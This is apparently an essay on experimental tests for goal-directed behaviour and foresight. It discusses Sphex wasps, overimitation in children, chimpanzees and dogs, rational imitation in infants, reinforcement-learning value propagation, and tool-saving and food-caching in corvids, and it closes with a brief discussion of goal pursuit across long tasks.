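Lena moves a tenth as far as the wind alone would have moved her. She might be trying to stay a metre from the kerb, or she might be following a painted line that happens to run a metre from it. We could find out by watching her where the line and the kerb separate.

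The test works well for identifying which outcome a behaviour maintains, but a thermostat would pass it too. To show that Lena is pursuing a goal, we would also have to change how much she wants to stay near the kerb, or what she believes will keep her there. If she hears that the road ahead is closed to cars and moves to the middle, her steering depends on more than a fixed correction.

Disturbances can also show that different parts of one behaviour have different causes. When a greylag goose sees an egg outside her nest, she hooks her bill over it and pulls it towards her, making small sideways movements that keep it from slipping away. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen reported in 1938 that if someone removes the egg halfway through the pull, the goose keeps drawing her bill back to the nest with nothing under it, but the sideways movements largely stop.

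The goose therefore adjusts her sideways movements to what the egg is doing, but the pull, once started, continues whether or not the egg is still there. This rules out that she keeps pulling because she perceives the egg getting closer to the nest, but it doesn't show why she started. A goal could start a sequence that then runs to its end, as with the monkey that finished pressing its series of buttons after the reward had already come. An evolved response to the sight of an egg would explain the goose's behaviour just as well.

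### The wasp that repeats her inspection

The digger wasp *Sphex* is a more famous example of rigid behaviour. The female paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in briefly, then comes out and pulls it in. In the popular version of the story, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside. She brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, and she repeats this forty times without ever pulling the cricket straight in. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter popularised the story, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

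*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) shows that the evidence was mixed from the start. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre published the observation in 1879. In one colony, all the wasps he tested kept repeating the inspection. In another colony of the same species, the first wasp dragged the cricket straight in after two or three attempts, and her neighbours did the same sooner or later. Fabre then found a third group that repeated the inspection every time, and concluded that the flexible wasps were exceptions.

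George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test on an American *Sphex* around 1900. On the first day, their wasp went back into the burrow alone after each of the first four times they moved her prey, but dragged it straight in after the fifth. The next day she took it in after they had moved it four times, and on the last day after she had gone in alone seven times. In 1931, a popular science book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells reported Fabre's forty repetitions and the Peckhams' contrary result in the same paragraph. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who listed that book among his references, retold the story in 1963 without the Peckhams' result or Fabre's name. Few of the later writers who quoted Wooldridge knew that the story needed checking.

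In 1985, Jane Brockmann published the most systematic test that Keijzer describes. She tried to move the prey of each of 31 wasps to 15 different places. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection all 15 times, while ten pulled the prey in earlier. Five gave up looking for it, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

The claim that the wasp never varies her routine is false, but it would also be wrong to conclude that wasps reason about their burrows. A wasp might skip the inspection after several repetitions simply because her response to the entrance has weakened. Even the wasps that keep repeating the inspection may have a use for it. Brockmann thinks that going back in is an adaptation to prey that can easily get stuck in the burrow. Parasites are another possible reason to look again. The experimenter's interference takes time, so something could have entered the burrow since the last inspection,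 even if an observer knows that nothing did.

### Missing goal or missing skill

An individual can fail a test because it lacks the relevant goal or because it can't do what the test requires. A driver reversing a trailer for the first time often turns the steering wheel the wrong way, because the trailer swings in the opposite direction from what she is used to. Her attempts to correct the error make it worse, much as the chicks' did. We don't doubt that she wants to park, partly because she also does other things that would help, such as stopping, asking for advice, or unhitching the trailer and pushing it into the space.

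An animal may persist with an action because it lacks an alternative. Keijzer also describes a 1959 study of another group of digger wasps, in which Walter Teschner noticed that some wasps use the visit to the burrow to turn around. They go in head first, turn inside, come out head first and grab the caterpillar. To skip the visit, such a wasp would have to learn to turn at the entrance. If she keeps going in, she may lack that skill, so her persistence is little evidence about whether she represents the caterpillar's place in the burrow as an outcome.

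It therefore helps to test animals on a version of the problem they meet in nature. On sandy slopes, caterpillars often slide away from the burrow without an experimenter moving them. Teschner watched one wasp lose her caterpillar this way six times when she let go of it to turn around. On the seventh attempt, the wasp took it by the middle, dragged it above the entrance, and held it back with her legs while she turned. We can't tell from one wasp how common such behaviour is, but a rule that only repeats the usual sequence wouldn't have produced this change. The same caution applies to animals that keep gesturing without success or mate with decoys, because they may not be able to tell that anything is wrong.

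Hershberger's chicks may also have been poor subjects for testing whether approach is goal-directed. They were only two weeks old when the experiment ended, and had spent most of their lives in small cages in the dark. Hershberger notes that Powers's theory allows an organism to reorganise itself eventually when its corrections keep making things worse. One could repeat the experiment with adult hens that had first learned to walk away from a full food cup to get food elsewhere. If these hens still chased the moving cup after a hundred trials, neither inexperience nor an inability to walk away from food could explain it.

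## Taking away the example to copy

*Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* describes raw copying, which does not lead to new ways of reaching the same end. We can test for it by working out what someone could have copied, taking away the example or making it useless, and seeing whether she finds new means to the same result.

Suppose pigeons keep landing on Priya's balcony, and she hangs old CDs from the railing because her neighbour does. We would first list the other deterrents she could have copied, such as the plastic owl across the street and the netting in a shop window. Then the neighbour moves away and the pigeons get used to the CDs. If Priya was only copying, she will leave the CDs up and do nothing more. If she wants the pigeons gone, she may try something that isn't on the list, such as standing forks upright in her flowerpots.

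Nobody can list everything an adult has seen others do, so experimenters prefer objects that are new to the participants. They can also demonstrate a method that the observer can't use. In *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings*, Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2010) gave chimpanzees a tube with peanuts at the bottom. The chimpanzees could reach the peanuts only by spitting in enough water to float them up. In one condition, a human poured water into the tube from a bottle. A chimpanzee that then spits water into the tube has copied the result but found the method itself. A few chimpanzees in an earlier study had worked out the solution without help, so the researchers needed to know how often the chimpanzees in the new study succeeded before any demonstration.

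### Steps that do nothing

In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) added useless steps to a demonstration to see who would copy them. A human showed 12 young chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary how to get food out of a box with a stick. She removed a bolt from the top and pushed the stick into the hole beneath, where it only hit a barrier. Then she opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out the food. There were two versions of the box, one opaque and one clear. With the clear box, the chimpanzees could see that the stick couldn't reach the food from the top.

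Six chimpanzees started with the opaque box, and typically put the stick into the useless hole in 59% of their insertions. When they moved on to the clear box, this fell to 6%. The other six started with the clear box and typically made 0% of their insertions into the useless hole. They mostly kept skipping it when they got the opaque box (8%), although they could no longer see the barrier. They had apparently applied something they learned from the first box to the second.

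The chimpanzees copied part of the demonstrator's method. Some had seen her lift the door and others had seen her slide it, and they tended to open it the way they had seen. But which steps they kept depended on what they could see of the box's workings. This fits goal pursuit, although Horner and Whiten acknowledge that a general rule that a stick must touch food to move it could also explain it. Leaving out a step also isn't the same as finding a new means, because the remaining steps could all be copies.

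Most of the chimpanzees did find one new method, which was to slip the stick through a gap behind the bolt without removing the bolt first. But this only got the stick into the useless hole more quickly. Individuals can find new ways to carry out a copied step as well as new ways to reach the final result, so we have to say beforehand which we are looking for.

Horner and Whiten also tested 16 children aged three and four. Those who started with the opaque box put the stick into the useless hole in 71% of insertions, and in 80% when they moved on to the clear box. The experimenter had told them to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward, a sticker, and had left the room.

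### Why children keep the useless steps

Researchers call this *overimitation*. *'Over-imitation'*, by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, defines it as copying steps that are visibly unnecessary for the goal. By this definition, neither the children nor the chimpanzees overimitated with the opaque box, because they couldn't see that the first steps did nothing.

One explanation is that children assume that whatever an adult does deliberately must help to get the sticker. They would then be pursuing the sticker with a false belief about how to get it. In support of this, Froese and Leavens (2014) report in *The direct perception hypothesis* that children go on copying useless steps even after an adult tells them not to. But in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, children who copied a useless action rated it as sillier than children who left it out did. We would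 expect the opposite if they copied it because they thought it was necessary.

Children may instead think that this is how one ought to open the box. Froese and Leavens describe children who protest when someone else leaves out a useless step, even after they have seen that person succeed without it. Some say they copied because they had to do it the way they were shown. But one three-year-old twisted a useless pin 161 times after an adult had twisted it 16 times, which is hard to explain as an attempt to follow the adult's procedure correctly.

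A third possibility is that children copy for social reasons, such as to please the adult or be like her. In a pilot study for the box experiment, children told the experimenter that they thought the game was about copying her, so she left the room in the main study. Hoehl and colleagues suspect that children also copy useless steps in experiments to show that they were paying attention. That can't fully explain the copying, because *Social Learning in the Real-World* found overimitation in children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment. Whether children like the demonstrator may matter mainly when they know they have a choice. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, children copied kind and unkind demonstrators equally until they learned that there were several ways to do the task, and then favoured the kind one.

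In *The role of context in “overimitation”*, March, Rigby Dames and colleagues propose that children see the movement itself as a goal, as adults did when they watched an animated character jump about in empty space. An experimenter showed 30 children aged two to five unusual ways of moving things, such as hopping coins across a table. The hopping had an obvious purpose when the coins ended up in a box, but not when they ended up at an unmarked spot on the table. On average, the children copied the unusual movement in 1.5 out of 2 tasks when it had no obvious purpose, and in 0.9 out of 2 when it did. In a further experiment, children also copied the movement more when it was a clearly inefficient way to reach an obvious result, which is closer to what happens with the puzzle box.

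Evidence from dogs makes some of these explanations less convincing as general accounts. Mackie and Huber (2024), in *Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver*, describe dogs that could get a ball by opening a bucket. Before opening it, their caregivers stepped on a box, which did nothing. Dogs copied this step even if they had already had a chance to learn from experience what each action did. A mistaken belief about the box therefore doesn't fully explain the copying, and the dogs seem unlikely to have thought there was a proper way to open a bucket.

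All of the explanations are consistent with a child wanting the sticker even though she copies a useless step. She may be mistaken about how to get it, or she may have a second goal, such as doing things properly or pleasing the adult. To find out which, we could let her open the box herself without the useless step, and then leave her alone with it. If she had thought the step was necessary, she should now drop it. If she wants to do things properly, she should keep the step and object when a newcomer leaves it out. If she wants to please the adult, whether she keeps the step should depend on whether the adult can find out what she did.

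Existing studies are difficult to combine into such a test. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation*, point out that the studies differ in who demonstrates, what reward children get and how experimenters answer their questions. Many also score only whether a child copies an action at all, so a child who taps the box once gets the same score as one who taps it five times. The number of taps matters here because a child who thinks the tapping is a ritual should care about it more than one who just enjoys tapping.

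### The lamp and the forehead

Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001), in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, argue that infants seldom copy an adult who uses her forehead while holding a blanket because they judge her reasons for the act. On their account, infants see that she had no choice because her hands were occupied, so they can use their own hands instead. If her hands are free, they infer that she must have a good reason to use her head and try it too.

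The infants in this study got to play with the lamp a week after the demonstration. Among those who had seen the adult's hands occupied and didn't copy her, more than half pointed at her, often smiling or giggling, so they probably remembered what she had done.

Every infant also pressed the lamp by hand at least once, and three quarters of those who used their heads had already turned it on by hand, so they didn't need their heads to get the light. Gergely and colleagues suggest that they may have wanted to find out what was special about using the head, or to remind the adult of her funny action. The wish to turn on the lamp can't by itself explain the forehead touch.

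Infants who press the lamp by hand seem to be using a method they didn't copy, because the adult had used only her forehead. But infants put their hands on almost anything, so this is weak evidence that they wanted the light. The evidence would be stronger if they pressed this lamp more often than an identical one that never lit up.

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, offer a simpler account of why infants copy selectively. A woman wrapped in a blanket is an odd sight, and infants who are looking at the blanket may pay less attention to her forehead. The researchers repeated the two original conditions and added two more:

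| What the infants saw | Share who used their heads |
|---|---|
| Hands free | 71% |
| Hands holding the blanket | 29% |
| Hands holding the blanket, which the infants were already used to | 73% |
| Hands free, with two red smiley faces on the table | 53% |

In the third condition, the woman wore the blanket while she played with the infant beforehand, and she kicked a ball instead of throwing it, so it should have been especially clear that she couldn't use her hands. If the infants judged her reasons, they should seldom have copied her, but they did so about as often as the infants who saw her hands free. The model by Lopes and colleagues, which drops use of the forehead from the goal whenever the hands are occupied, doesn't predict this either.

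The evidence that distraction reduces copying is weaker. The smiley faces should have drawn the infants' attention away, but 53% of infants in that condition copied, and that rate didn't differ significantly from the rate in either original group. Each group had only 14 or 15 infants, so the experiment might have missed a real difference.

Posture could also matter. Infants lean on their hands when they lower their heads to the lamp, so they may find it easier to copy an adult whose hands are on the table. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* reports that infants copied most often when the adult's hands were on the table, including when each hand rested on a ball. But posture doesn't explain why infants who were used to the blanket copied so often, because the adult's hands were still under it. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence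 for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, also argue that the posture results have other explanations.

Paulus (2012), in *Is It Rational to Assume that Infants Imitate Rationally?*, doubts that infants can judge an adult's reasons. They would have to know what she is able to do, relate her body to their own, and consider what she could have done instead. But even children of two and a half have trouble choosing which of two people could help them, for example when they need someone tall to fetch something from a high cupboard. This makes elaborate reasoning in infants doubtful, but it doesn't rule out something simpler, because noticing that a person's hands are full may be easier than choosing a helper.

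### Good solutions that nobody understands

People can also copy something for a purpose without knowing how it works. Hoehl and colleagues mention the cargo cults of Melanesia, whose members built wooden planes and radio stations after seeing those of the Europeans. They hoped to persuade their ancestors to send them goods. The planes didn't work, but their builders were still pursuing a goal.

Copying can also produce things that do work. In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues asked people to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible by moving weights along its spokes. Participants worked in chains, and each person saw some of the previous person's wheels and their speeds. The wheels got faster along the chain, but later participants were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two new wheels would be faster. In some chains, people could also pass on a written theory.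 The theories didn't speed up the improvement, because most covered only one of the relevant factors and led the next person to ignore the others.

François Osiurak and colleagues challenged this conclusion in 2021. In a partial replication, they found that people's understanding did improve along with the wheels. They argue that the ability to reason about physical objects is important for improving technology, and that people get ideas from what others have made.

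The dispute is about whether people understood the wheel, not whether they were trying to make it fast. Someone who keeps the fastest wheel she has seen and makes a small change to it can be pursuing speed without knowing why the change helps. But the experiment does show that we can't infer from a clever design that its maker understood why it works, because a chain of people who each keep what went well can improve the wheel without any of them being able to explain the result.

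We could separate the goal from the understanding by telling participants halfway through that the slowest wheel now wins. Someone who wants to win should immediately stop building fast wheels. If she only remembers how fast each wheel was, she can go back to the slowest one she has seen. If she understands how the weights work, she can design a slower wheel that nobody has built before.

### Skills that need a demonstrator

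Two studies published in 2024 tested whether animals can learn from others what they fail to discover alone. Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box that opened only if they pushed one tab out of the way and then pushed another. Bees that had many days with the box but no demonstrator didn't learn to open it. The experimenters could train demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first push as well. Some untrained bees then learned both steps from these demonstrators, although they never got a reward for the first step alone.

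Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues did something similar with two groups of chimpanzees in Zambia. To get peanuts from a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a ball, hold a drawer open, put the ball in and close the drawer. None of the chimpanzees managed this in three months with the box and the balls. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and others in both groups learned to do it too.

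These results are good evidence about origin. The animals that learned from a demonstrator probably wouldn't have acquired the skill otherwise in the time they had. It doesn't follow that no animal could ever invent it. Suppose that 60 animals each have a 5% chance of solving a box alone, independently of one another. The chance that none of them does is

$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.046,$$

or about one in 22. But in a population of a thousand, we would expect around 50 inventors, and one may be enough if the others learn from it.

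Researchers can also test what animals learn from a demonstrator by using "ghost" experiments, in which the parts of a device move without anyone visibly moving them. If an animal learns just as well from this, it didn't need to see the actions. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* reports that apes learn more elaborate skills better when they see another individual perform them. It also describes a young chimpanzee that made nut-cracking movements while watching an older one crack nuts. The young chimpanzee had no hammer or nut, so it can't have been trying to reproduce the result.

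None of this shows what controls the skill once an animal has it. A bee may push the first tab because it has learned that this clears the way to the sugar, or because it has learned to push one tab and then the other. We could remove the first tab and see whether the bee goes straight to the second. With a chimpanzee, we could put a ball in the open drawer beforehand. If the chimpanzee just closes the drawer, it is adjusting to what still needs doing, but if it fetches another ball, it is more likely repeating a sequence. Neither test requires the animal to be able to invent the skill.

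### New behaviour that keeps leading to one result

Doing something one hasn't seen others do is, by itself, weak evidence of a goal. Priya might put forks in her flowerpots just because she has run out of space in the kitchen. She might be generalising from the metal spikes she has seen on ledges, without thinking about what they are for. Or she might be combining two things she has copied, by hanging a plastic owl from the string that held the CDs.

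The evidence is much stronger if Priya's new acts differ in form but keep having the same effect. Suppose she also moves her bird feeder to the garden, covers the warm spot where the pigeons sit and sets a sprinkler to go off at dawn. These acts don't resemble one another or the CDs, so similarity in form doesn't explain them. Recombining copied pieces doesn't explain why she chose combinations that all make the balcony worse for pigeons.

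We can estimate how surprising this is, but only if we count all of her new acts. Say that one in five of the things she might do on the balcony would put pigeons off, and that she chooses among them independently of that effect. If she does six new things, the chance that all six put pigeons off is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^6 = \frac{1}{15{,}625}.$$

If she did 30 new things and we noticed only the six that put pigeons off, there would be nothing to explain, because we would expect six by chance. The acts must also be separate decisions. If she read one article with six tips about pigeons and followed them all, she might have copied the whole set.

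Convergence could also come from trial and error. If Priya tries many things at random and repeats those that were followed by a quiet morning, her behaviour will converge on acts that put pigeons off, even if she never thinks about pigeons. Her first attempts are therefore more informative than her later ones. If most of the things she tries for the first time make sense as ways to put pigeons off, trial and error on this balcony doesn't explain why she chose them, because she hasn't yet seen how they turn out.

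An evolved rule could still guide an animal's first attempts, as it guides a spider's detours towards its prey. We can check for this by changing the value of the outcome. Suppose Priya learns that a pair of rare doves would nest on her balcony if she left it alone, and decides she wants them there. If she had been acting to keep birds away, we would expect her to take down the CDs, remove the forks and turn off the sprinkler, even though she learned to use each of them in a different way and at a different time.

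## Testing how far ahead the behaviour looks

Saving, studying and hoarding food all require a sacrifice now and bring a benefit later. Practice alone can lead to these choices, so they don't show that whoever makes them foresees the benefit.

Suppose Hanna has a basket of plums. She can sell them at her gate for £1. Or she can spend £1 on sugar and cook jam, carry the jars to town in the next step, and sell them to a grocer for £5 in the step after that. If money loses a tenth of its worth to her with every step she has to wait, her discount factor is 0.9, and making jam is worth

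$$-1 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.9^2 \times 5 = 3.05.$$

Selling the plums is worth only 1, so someone who can work this out will make jam as soon as she hears about the grocer.

Someone who sells her plums at the gate for £1 may foresee the £5 from jam as well as someone who makes it, but be too impatient to wait. With a discount factor of *γ*, jam is the better choice only if −1 + 5*γ*² is more than 1, which requires *γ* to be above about 0.63.

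### How value spreads back

Now suppose that Hanna never looks ahead and has only cached values. To learn a series of acts, she credits each act with its immediate reward *r* plus the discounted value of the best act available next:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha(r + \gamma Q_{\text{next}} - Q).$$

Let every value start at 0, and let *α* be 1, so that each experience completely replaces the old value. These are her values after each of the first three times she makes and sells jam:

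| Round | Cooking jam | Carrying it to town | Selling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | −1 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 4.5 | 5 |

In the first round, only selling the jam gains value. In the second, carrying the jars gains value because it leads to selling, and in the third, cooking gains value because it leads to carrying. Hanna now values making jam exactly as much as a planner would, but she doesn't need to think of the grocer when she buys the sugar. With a learning rate of ½, the value of cooking would overtake that of selling the plums in the fifth round.

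Schmied's argument that people copy their long-term plans relies on the premise that they can't learn from outcomes that arrive long after the behaviour. The example shows that they can, at least when they repeat the same steps. But after two rounds, cooking still has a value of −1. If Hanna always did whatever had the highest value, she would make jam once and never again. Something else has to keep her making jam until the value of cooking rises enough. In a simulation in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, animals learned to wait for a later reward, but they learned slowly because they first had to wait by chance. Copying could also help. Hanna might make jam for the first few seasons because her mother did, and carry on because of the rewards it has brought.

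Learning this way takes many repetitions, as it did for the rats in the maze. The final reward doesn't strengthen the first step of a twenty-step plan until about the twentieth repetition. The steps also have to follow one another in a recognisable order, unlike the events between ordering a cake and eating it.

Memory can bridge the delay between an action and its result. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, simulated birds that hide food and return for it later. When a simulated bird checks a hiding place, it recalls what it hid there, and what it finds there directly changes its tendency to hide that food in that place again. One of Schmied's readers suggested something similar for people.

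Schmied's premise is therefore wrong about plans that people repeat. It is more plausible for plans they carry out once or twice in a lifetime, such as training for a career. But people can't have learned such a plan by practising it, so the main alternative to his explanation is foresight.

### Changing the distant outcome

Suppose Hanna has made jam for years when the grocer announces that he will pay only £1 from now on. Making jam is now worth −1 + 0.81 × 1 = −0.19. If Hanna is planning, she will sell her next basket of plums at the gate. If she has only cached values, cooking still has a value of 3.05. She will make jam three more times, because the lower price changes the value of selling the first time, carrying the second and cooking the third. As *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains, a system that caches values can't adjust to a change until it has experienced the long-term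 consequences of its actions.

This gives us a decisive test against cached values. We change the distant outcome once, give no new practice of the earlier steps, and see whether the first step changes. Ordinary devaluation works the same way, except that here the outcome is several steps away from the behaviour we measure. An experimenter can't tell an animal about a new price, so they would let it encounter the changed outcome separately, as if someone handed Hanna a few jars to sell outside the grocer's shop. That would lower the cached value of selling jam but not of cooking it.

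As with the rats' two foods, we would also need a comparison. If Hanna pickles cucumbers for the same grocer and their price hasn't changed, she should keep pickling them.

A change in behaviour that comes only after a pause can still be evidence of planning. Someone who knows where each step leads can go through the steps in her head overnight and choose differently in the morning. The planning agents that followed an expert through a grid also went through steps this way between their moves. Cached values alone don't explain such a change, because it depends on knowing what leads to what.

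We can measure how far ahead someone looks by changing outcomes at different numbers of steps ahead. Suppose Hanna thinks only as far as the journey to town and relies on a cached value for arriving there. She would stop cooking if she heard that the road was closed, but not if she heard that the grocer was paying less. Evidence that someone foresees the next step is therefore not evidence that she foresees the final outcome.

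### Ravens that save tools

*Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) tested whether ravens save objects they will need later. Four of the five hand-raised ravens took part in each of two tasks. In one task, the birds learned to use a stone to get food from an apparatus. In the other, they had 35 trials to learn to trade a token with a human for food. They also had a chance to learn that certain other objects were useless.

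Before the first test, each bird saw the apparatus or the human but had no stone or token to use. An hour later, in a different place, it could choose between the useful object and three useless ones. The apparatus or the human came back 15 minutes later. In their first trials, the ravens chose the useful object all eight times and later used it six times. Overall, they chose the token 143 times out of 144. When the wait was 17 hours, they chose and used the stone in 89% of trials and the token in 96%.

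In another experiment, the tray also held a piece of food that the ravens liked less than the later reward. They still took the stone or token about 73% of the time, and 100% of the time when they could use it straight away. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that the birds were considering when they would get the reward, because an object they valued for its own sake should be equally attractive whatever the delay.

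Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf replied in 2017 with a possible simpler explanation, that the ravens chose the stone and the token because earlier rewards had made these objects attractive. The ravens' success in the first trials doesn't rule this out, because they had already used the objects to get food, even though they had never had to save them before.

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, tested this idea in a simulation. His simulated animals store a value for each action in each situation, and also a value *w* for each thing they perceive:

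$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(u' + w' - w).$$

Here *u′* and *w′* are the inborn and learned values of whatever the animal perceives next. Animal trainers rely on the same process when they sound a click before every treat, until the animal will work just to hear the click. In the simulation, the large reward was worth 6 and the small one 2. With enough training, the learned value of the token approaches 6, so a simulated raven usually ignores the small reward even though it does not think about the future.

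The 17-hour wait is also consistent with this explanation, since animals remember such values for a long time. Lind compares the ravens to a dog that has learned to put its toys in a basket. The dog still remembers this the next day, which doesn't require foresight.

Much like the real ravens, the simulated ones chose the useful object less often when the small reward was on the tray, and almost always when there was no delay. Lind points out that without the delay, every correct choice could lead directly to food. The no-delay experiment also came last, after the birds had earned many rewards with the same objects. The simulation also reproduced the lower success of orangutans and bonobos in a similar experiment by Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call, in which the apes had less training and no chance to learn beforehand which objects were useless. When Lind removed *w*, the simulated animals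 no longer learned to choose the useful objects.

The simulation doesn't show that ravens choose in this way. Lind had to guess how much they liked each food and how attractive they found the objects at the start, and his simulated ravens did worse with the stone than real ravens did. But the experiments can't rule out his explanation, because the ravens had always got food for using the useful object before the tests and kept getting it during them.

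A better test would first train ravens with both the stone and the token. They would then see several times that the apparatus is empty, while they have no stone to put in it. If they prefer the token the first time they can choose between the two, a stored value for the stone doesn't explain that preference. The birds should get no rewards during the test itself, as in the devaluation tests. Lind also recommends this.

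Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, trained crows on a sequence in which they saw an apparatus with food in it, chose one of five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. They conclude that the crows can plan for specific future events. Taylor and Suddendorf, who had criticised the raven study, are co-authors. Because the crows see the apparatus first, experimenters can vary which object will be useful, so a bird that always takes its most valuable object will often be wrong. A bird could still succeed with a cached value for taking a certain object after seeing a certain apparatus, unless it has never earned food with that combination in that order.

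### Jays that store breakfast

Raby and colleagues (2007) gave western scrub-jays a problem that they couldn't have solved by repeating what had worked. For six days, the birds spent each morning in one of two rooms. One room always had food in the morning, and the other had none for the first two hours. The food was powdered, so the birds couldn't hide it. Then one evening they unexpectedly got whole pieces of food and could hide them in either room. According to *Time in mind*, the eight birds hid an average of about 16 items in the room without breakfast and about 5 in the other.

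The jays hadn't hidden food in these rooms earlier in the experiment, so they had no cached value for hiding it there. But the psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested that jays may tend to hide food wherever they haven't found that food before. Such a rule would spread out their stores and protect the food from thieves. A secure breakfast would then be an as-if goal. The simulated birds of Brea and colleagues follow a similar rule, gradually becoming more likely to hide food where they have been hungry.

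Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future*, designed an experiment in which planning and Shettleworth's rule lead to opposite choices. Eurasian jays visited compartments A, B and C in turn over nine days. Some of them found food on every odd day and none on even days:

| Compartment | Earlier visits | Next visit |
|---|---|---|
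| A | Day 1 food, day 4 none, day 7 food | Day 10, none |
| B | Day 2 none, day 5 food, day 8 none | Day 11, food |
| C | Day 3 food, day 6 none, day 9 food | Day 12, none |

A jay that plans should hide food in A, where it will be hungry the next day, and perhaps also in C. A jay that compensates for past shortages should choose B, where it has found food only once. The six birds that completed the test did neither. Spreading food evenly was the best-fitting explanation, with a probability of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for Shettleworth's rule and 0.002 for planning. In an earlier version with two kinds of food, the compartment didn't seem to matter either.

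This is weak evidence that Eurasian jays can't plan. Amodio and colleagues tested each bird only once in each experiment, and the birds had to keep track of two overlapping cycles after three short visits to each compartment. Food is unlikely to come and go in this way in the wild. Still, the result makes it harder to assume that either explanation of the scrub-jays' behaviour is correct.

*Dimensions of corvid consciousness* reports that the breakfast result didn't replicate in another species, the Canada jay. Brea and colleagues note that the Canada jay study had only six birds, which may have been too few. They simulated 28 published experiments with food-hiding birds. Only about half of the simulations with the original numbers of birds reproduced the most important statistical results, compared with 85–90% of those with ten times as many. Small samples also make the original positive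 result less certain, so the breakfast experiment should be repeated with more scrub-jays.

Correia and colleagues (2007) tested whether scrub-jays can provide for an appetite they don't have yet. The experimenters let the birds eat one kind of food until they were tired of it, then let them hide food. Before recovering what they had hidden, some of the birds ate their fill of a second kind, so they would want the first kind again. After experiencing this once, these birds tended to hide the kind they would want later, even though they were tired of it at the time.

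According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Suddendorf and Michael Corballis objected that the jays didn't prefer to store the food that would become more desirable. Even if the jays did, they could have learned this preference when they first recovered their food. A jay that finds food it wants may remember hiding it and become more likely to hide that food again. Such learning wouldn't explain the breakfast experiment, in which the birds could hide food only once.

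Brea and colleagues compared simulated birds that learn when they recover food with simulated birds that plan by replaying past events before deciding where to hide food. The birds that learned at recovery, and also tended to store food where they had been hungry, matched the results of the 28 experiments at least as well as the birds that planned. The experiments therefore don't show that jays foresee their needs, but they don't rule it out either.

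It is also unclear whether jays care how long they must wait to recover the food they hide. In *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays*, the birds hid similar amounts of food whether they would get it back after 1, 25 or 49 hours. They may value food equally after each delay, or they may not represent the delay at all.

### Long plans in people

People can hear about a distant change years before it affects them, which makes the decisive test easier to run. Suppose Tomas says he is studying law because he wants to become a notary. Qualifying takes years of exams, and his parents and teachers approve of every step. He might be pursuing the job or doing what people expect of a promising student.

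Now the government announces that notaries will lose most of their work in ten years. The exams are the same, and Tomas's parents are still proud of him. If he is working towards a good career as a notary and believes the news, he should drop the optional course that only notaries need and keep the ones that would help him in another legal job. If he is just following the steps expected of him, he will keep taking the course until his teachers or classmates start treating it as a bad idea.

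The timing matters because news like this soon changes what other people expect. The evidence for planning is stronger if Tomas changes course before anyone around him reacts, and if students who want to become judges don't make the same change. We could also test the reverse case, where his friends start to admire another career while the prospects for notaries stay the same. A student who is pursuing the job would then have less reason to change than one who is trying to meet expectations.

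Tomas may look ahead only part of the way. If he switches courses when a law firm changes its requirements for next summer, but not when he learns that the job at the end is disappearing, he is planning for the summer. Beyond that, he may be relying on the good reputation of a law degree. His behaviour would then support Schmied's account of the distant part of the plan but not the nearer part.

Continuing with the course doesn't prove that Tomas never had the goal. He may doubt the announcement, or expect to earn enough in the first ten years. As with Ana's trains, we would have to ask him before the news arrives what he believes and what would make him give up the plan.

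### Turning back towards a target

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that the ability to succeed at long tasks more or less goes together with wanting things. Unexpected obstacles keep arising, so anything that reliably reaches a distant target has to keep correcting its course. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about what happens inside. For example, a chess program that wins however its opponent plays acts as if it wanted checkmate.

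A simple calculation shows why length matters. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and at each step there is a 5% chance of an obstacle that stops anyone who just follows a script. The chance of finishing by script is

$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08.$$

Someone who can get round nine obstacles out of ten has a 0.5% chance of failing at each step, so their chance of finishing all 50 steps is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%.

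But a person may finish because someone else corrects their course. A traveller who misses two connections may still reach Lima because the airline rebooks her each time and tells her which gate to go to. Tomas could get through law school in the same way if a tutor steps in whenever he fails an exam. To find out who is making the corrections, we would have to take away the help.

Getting back on course doesn't require foresight either. A learner with cached values can return to its usual route from any place where it has learned what to do. Its recovery is hard to explain this way only when the obstacle is unfamiliar, and even then a fixed rule may be enough, as it is for a thermostat.

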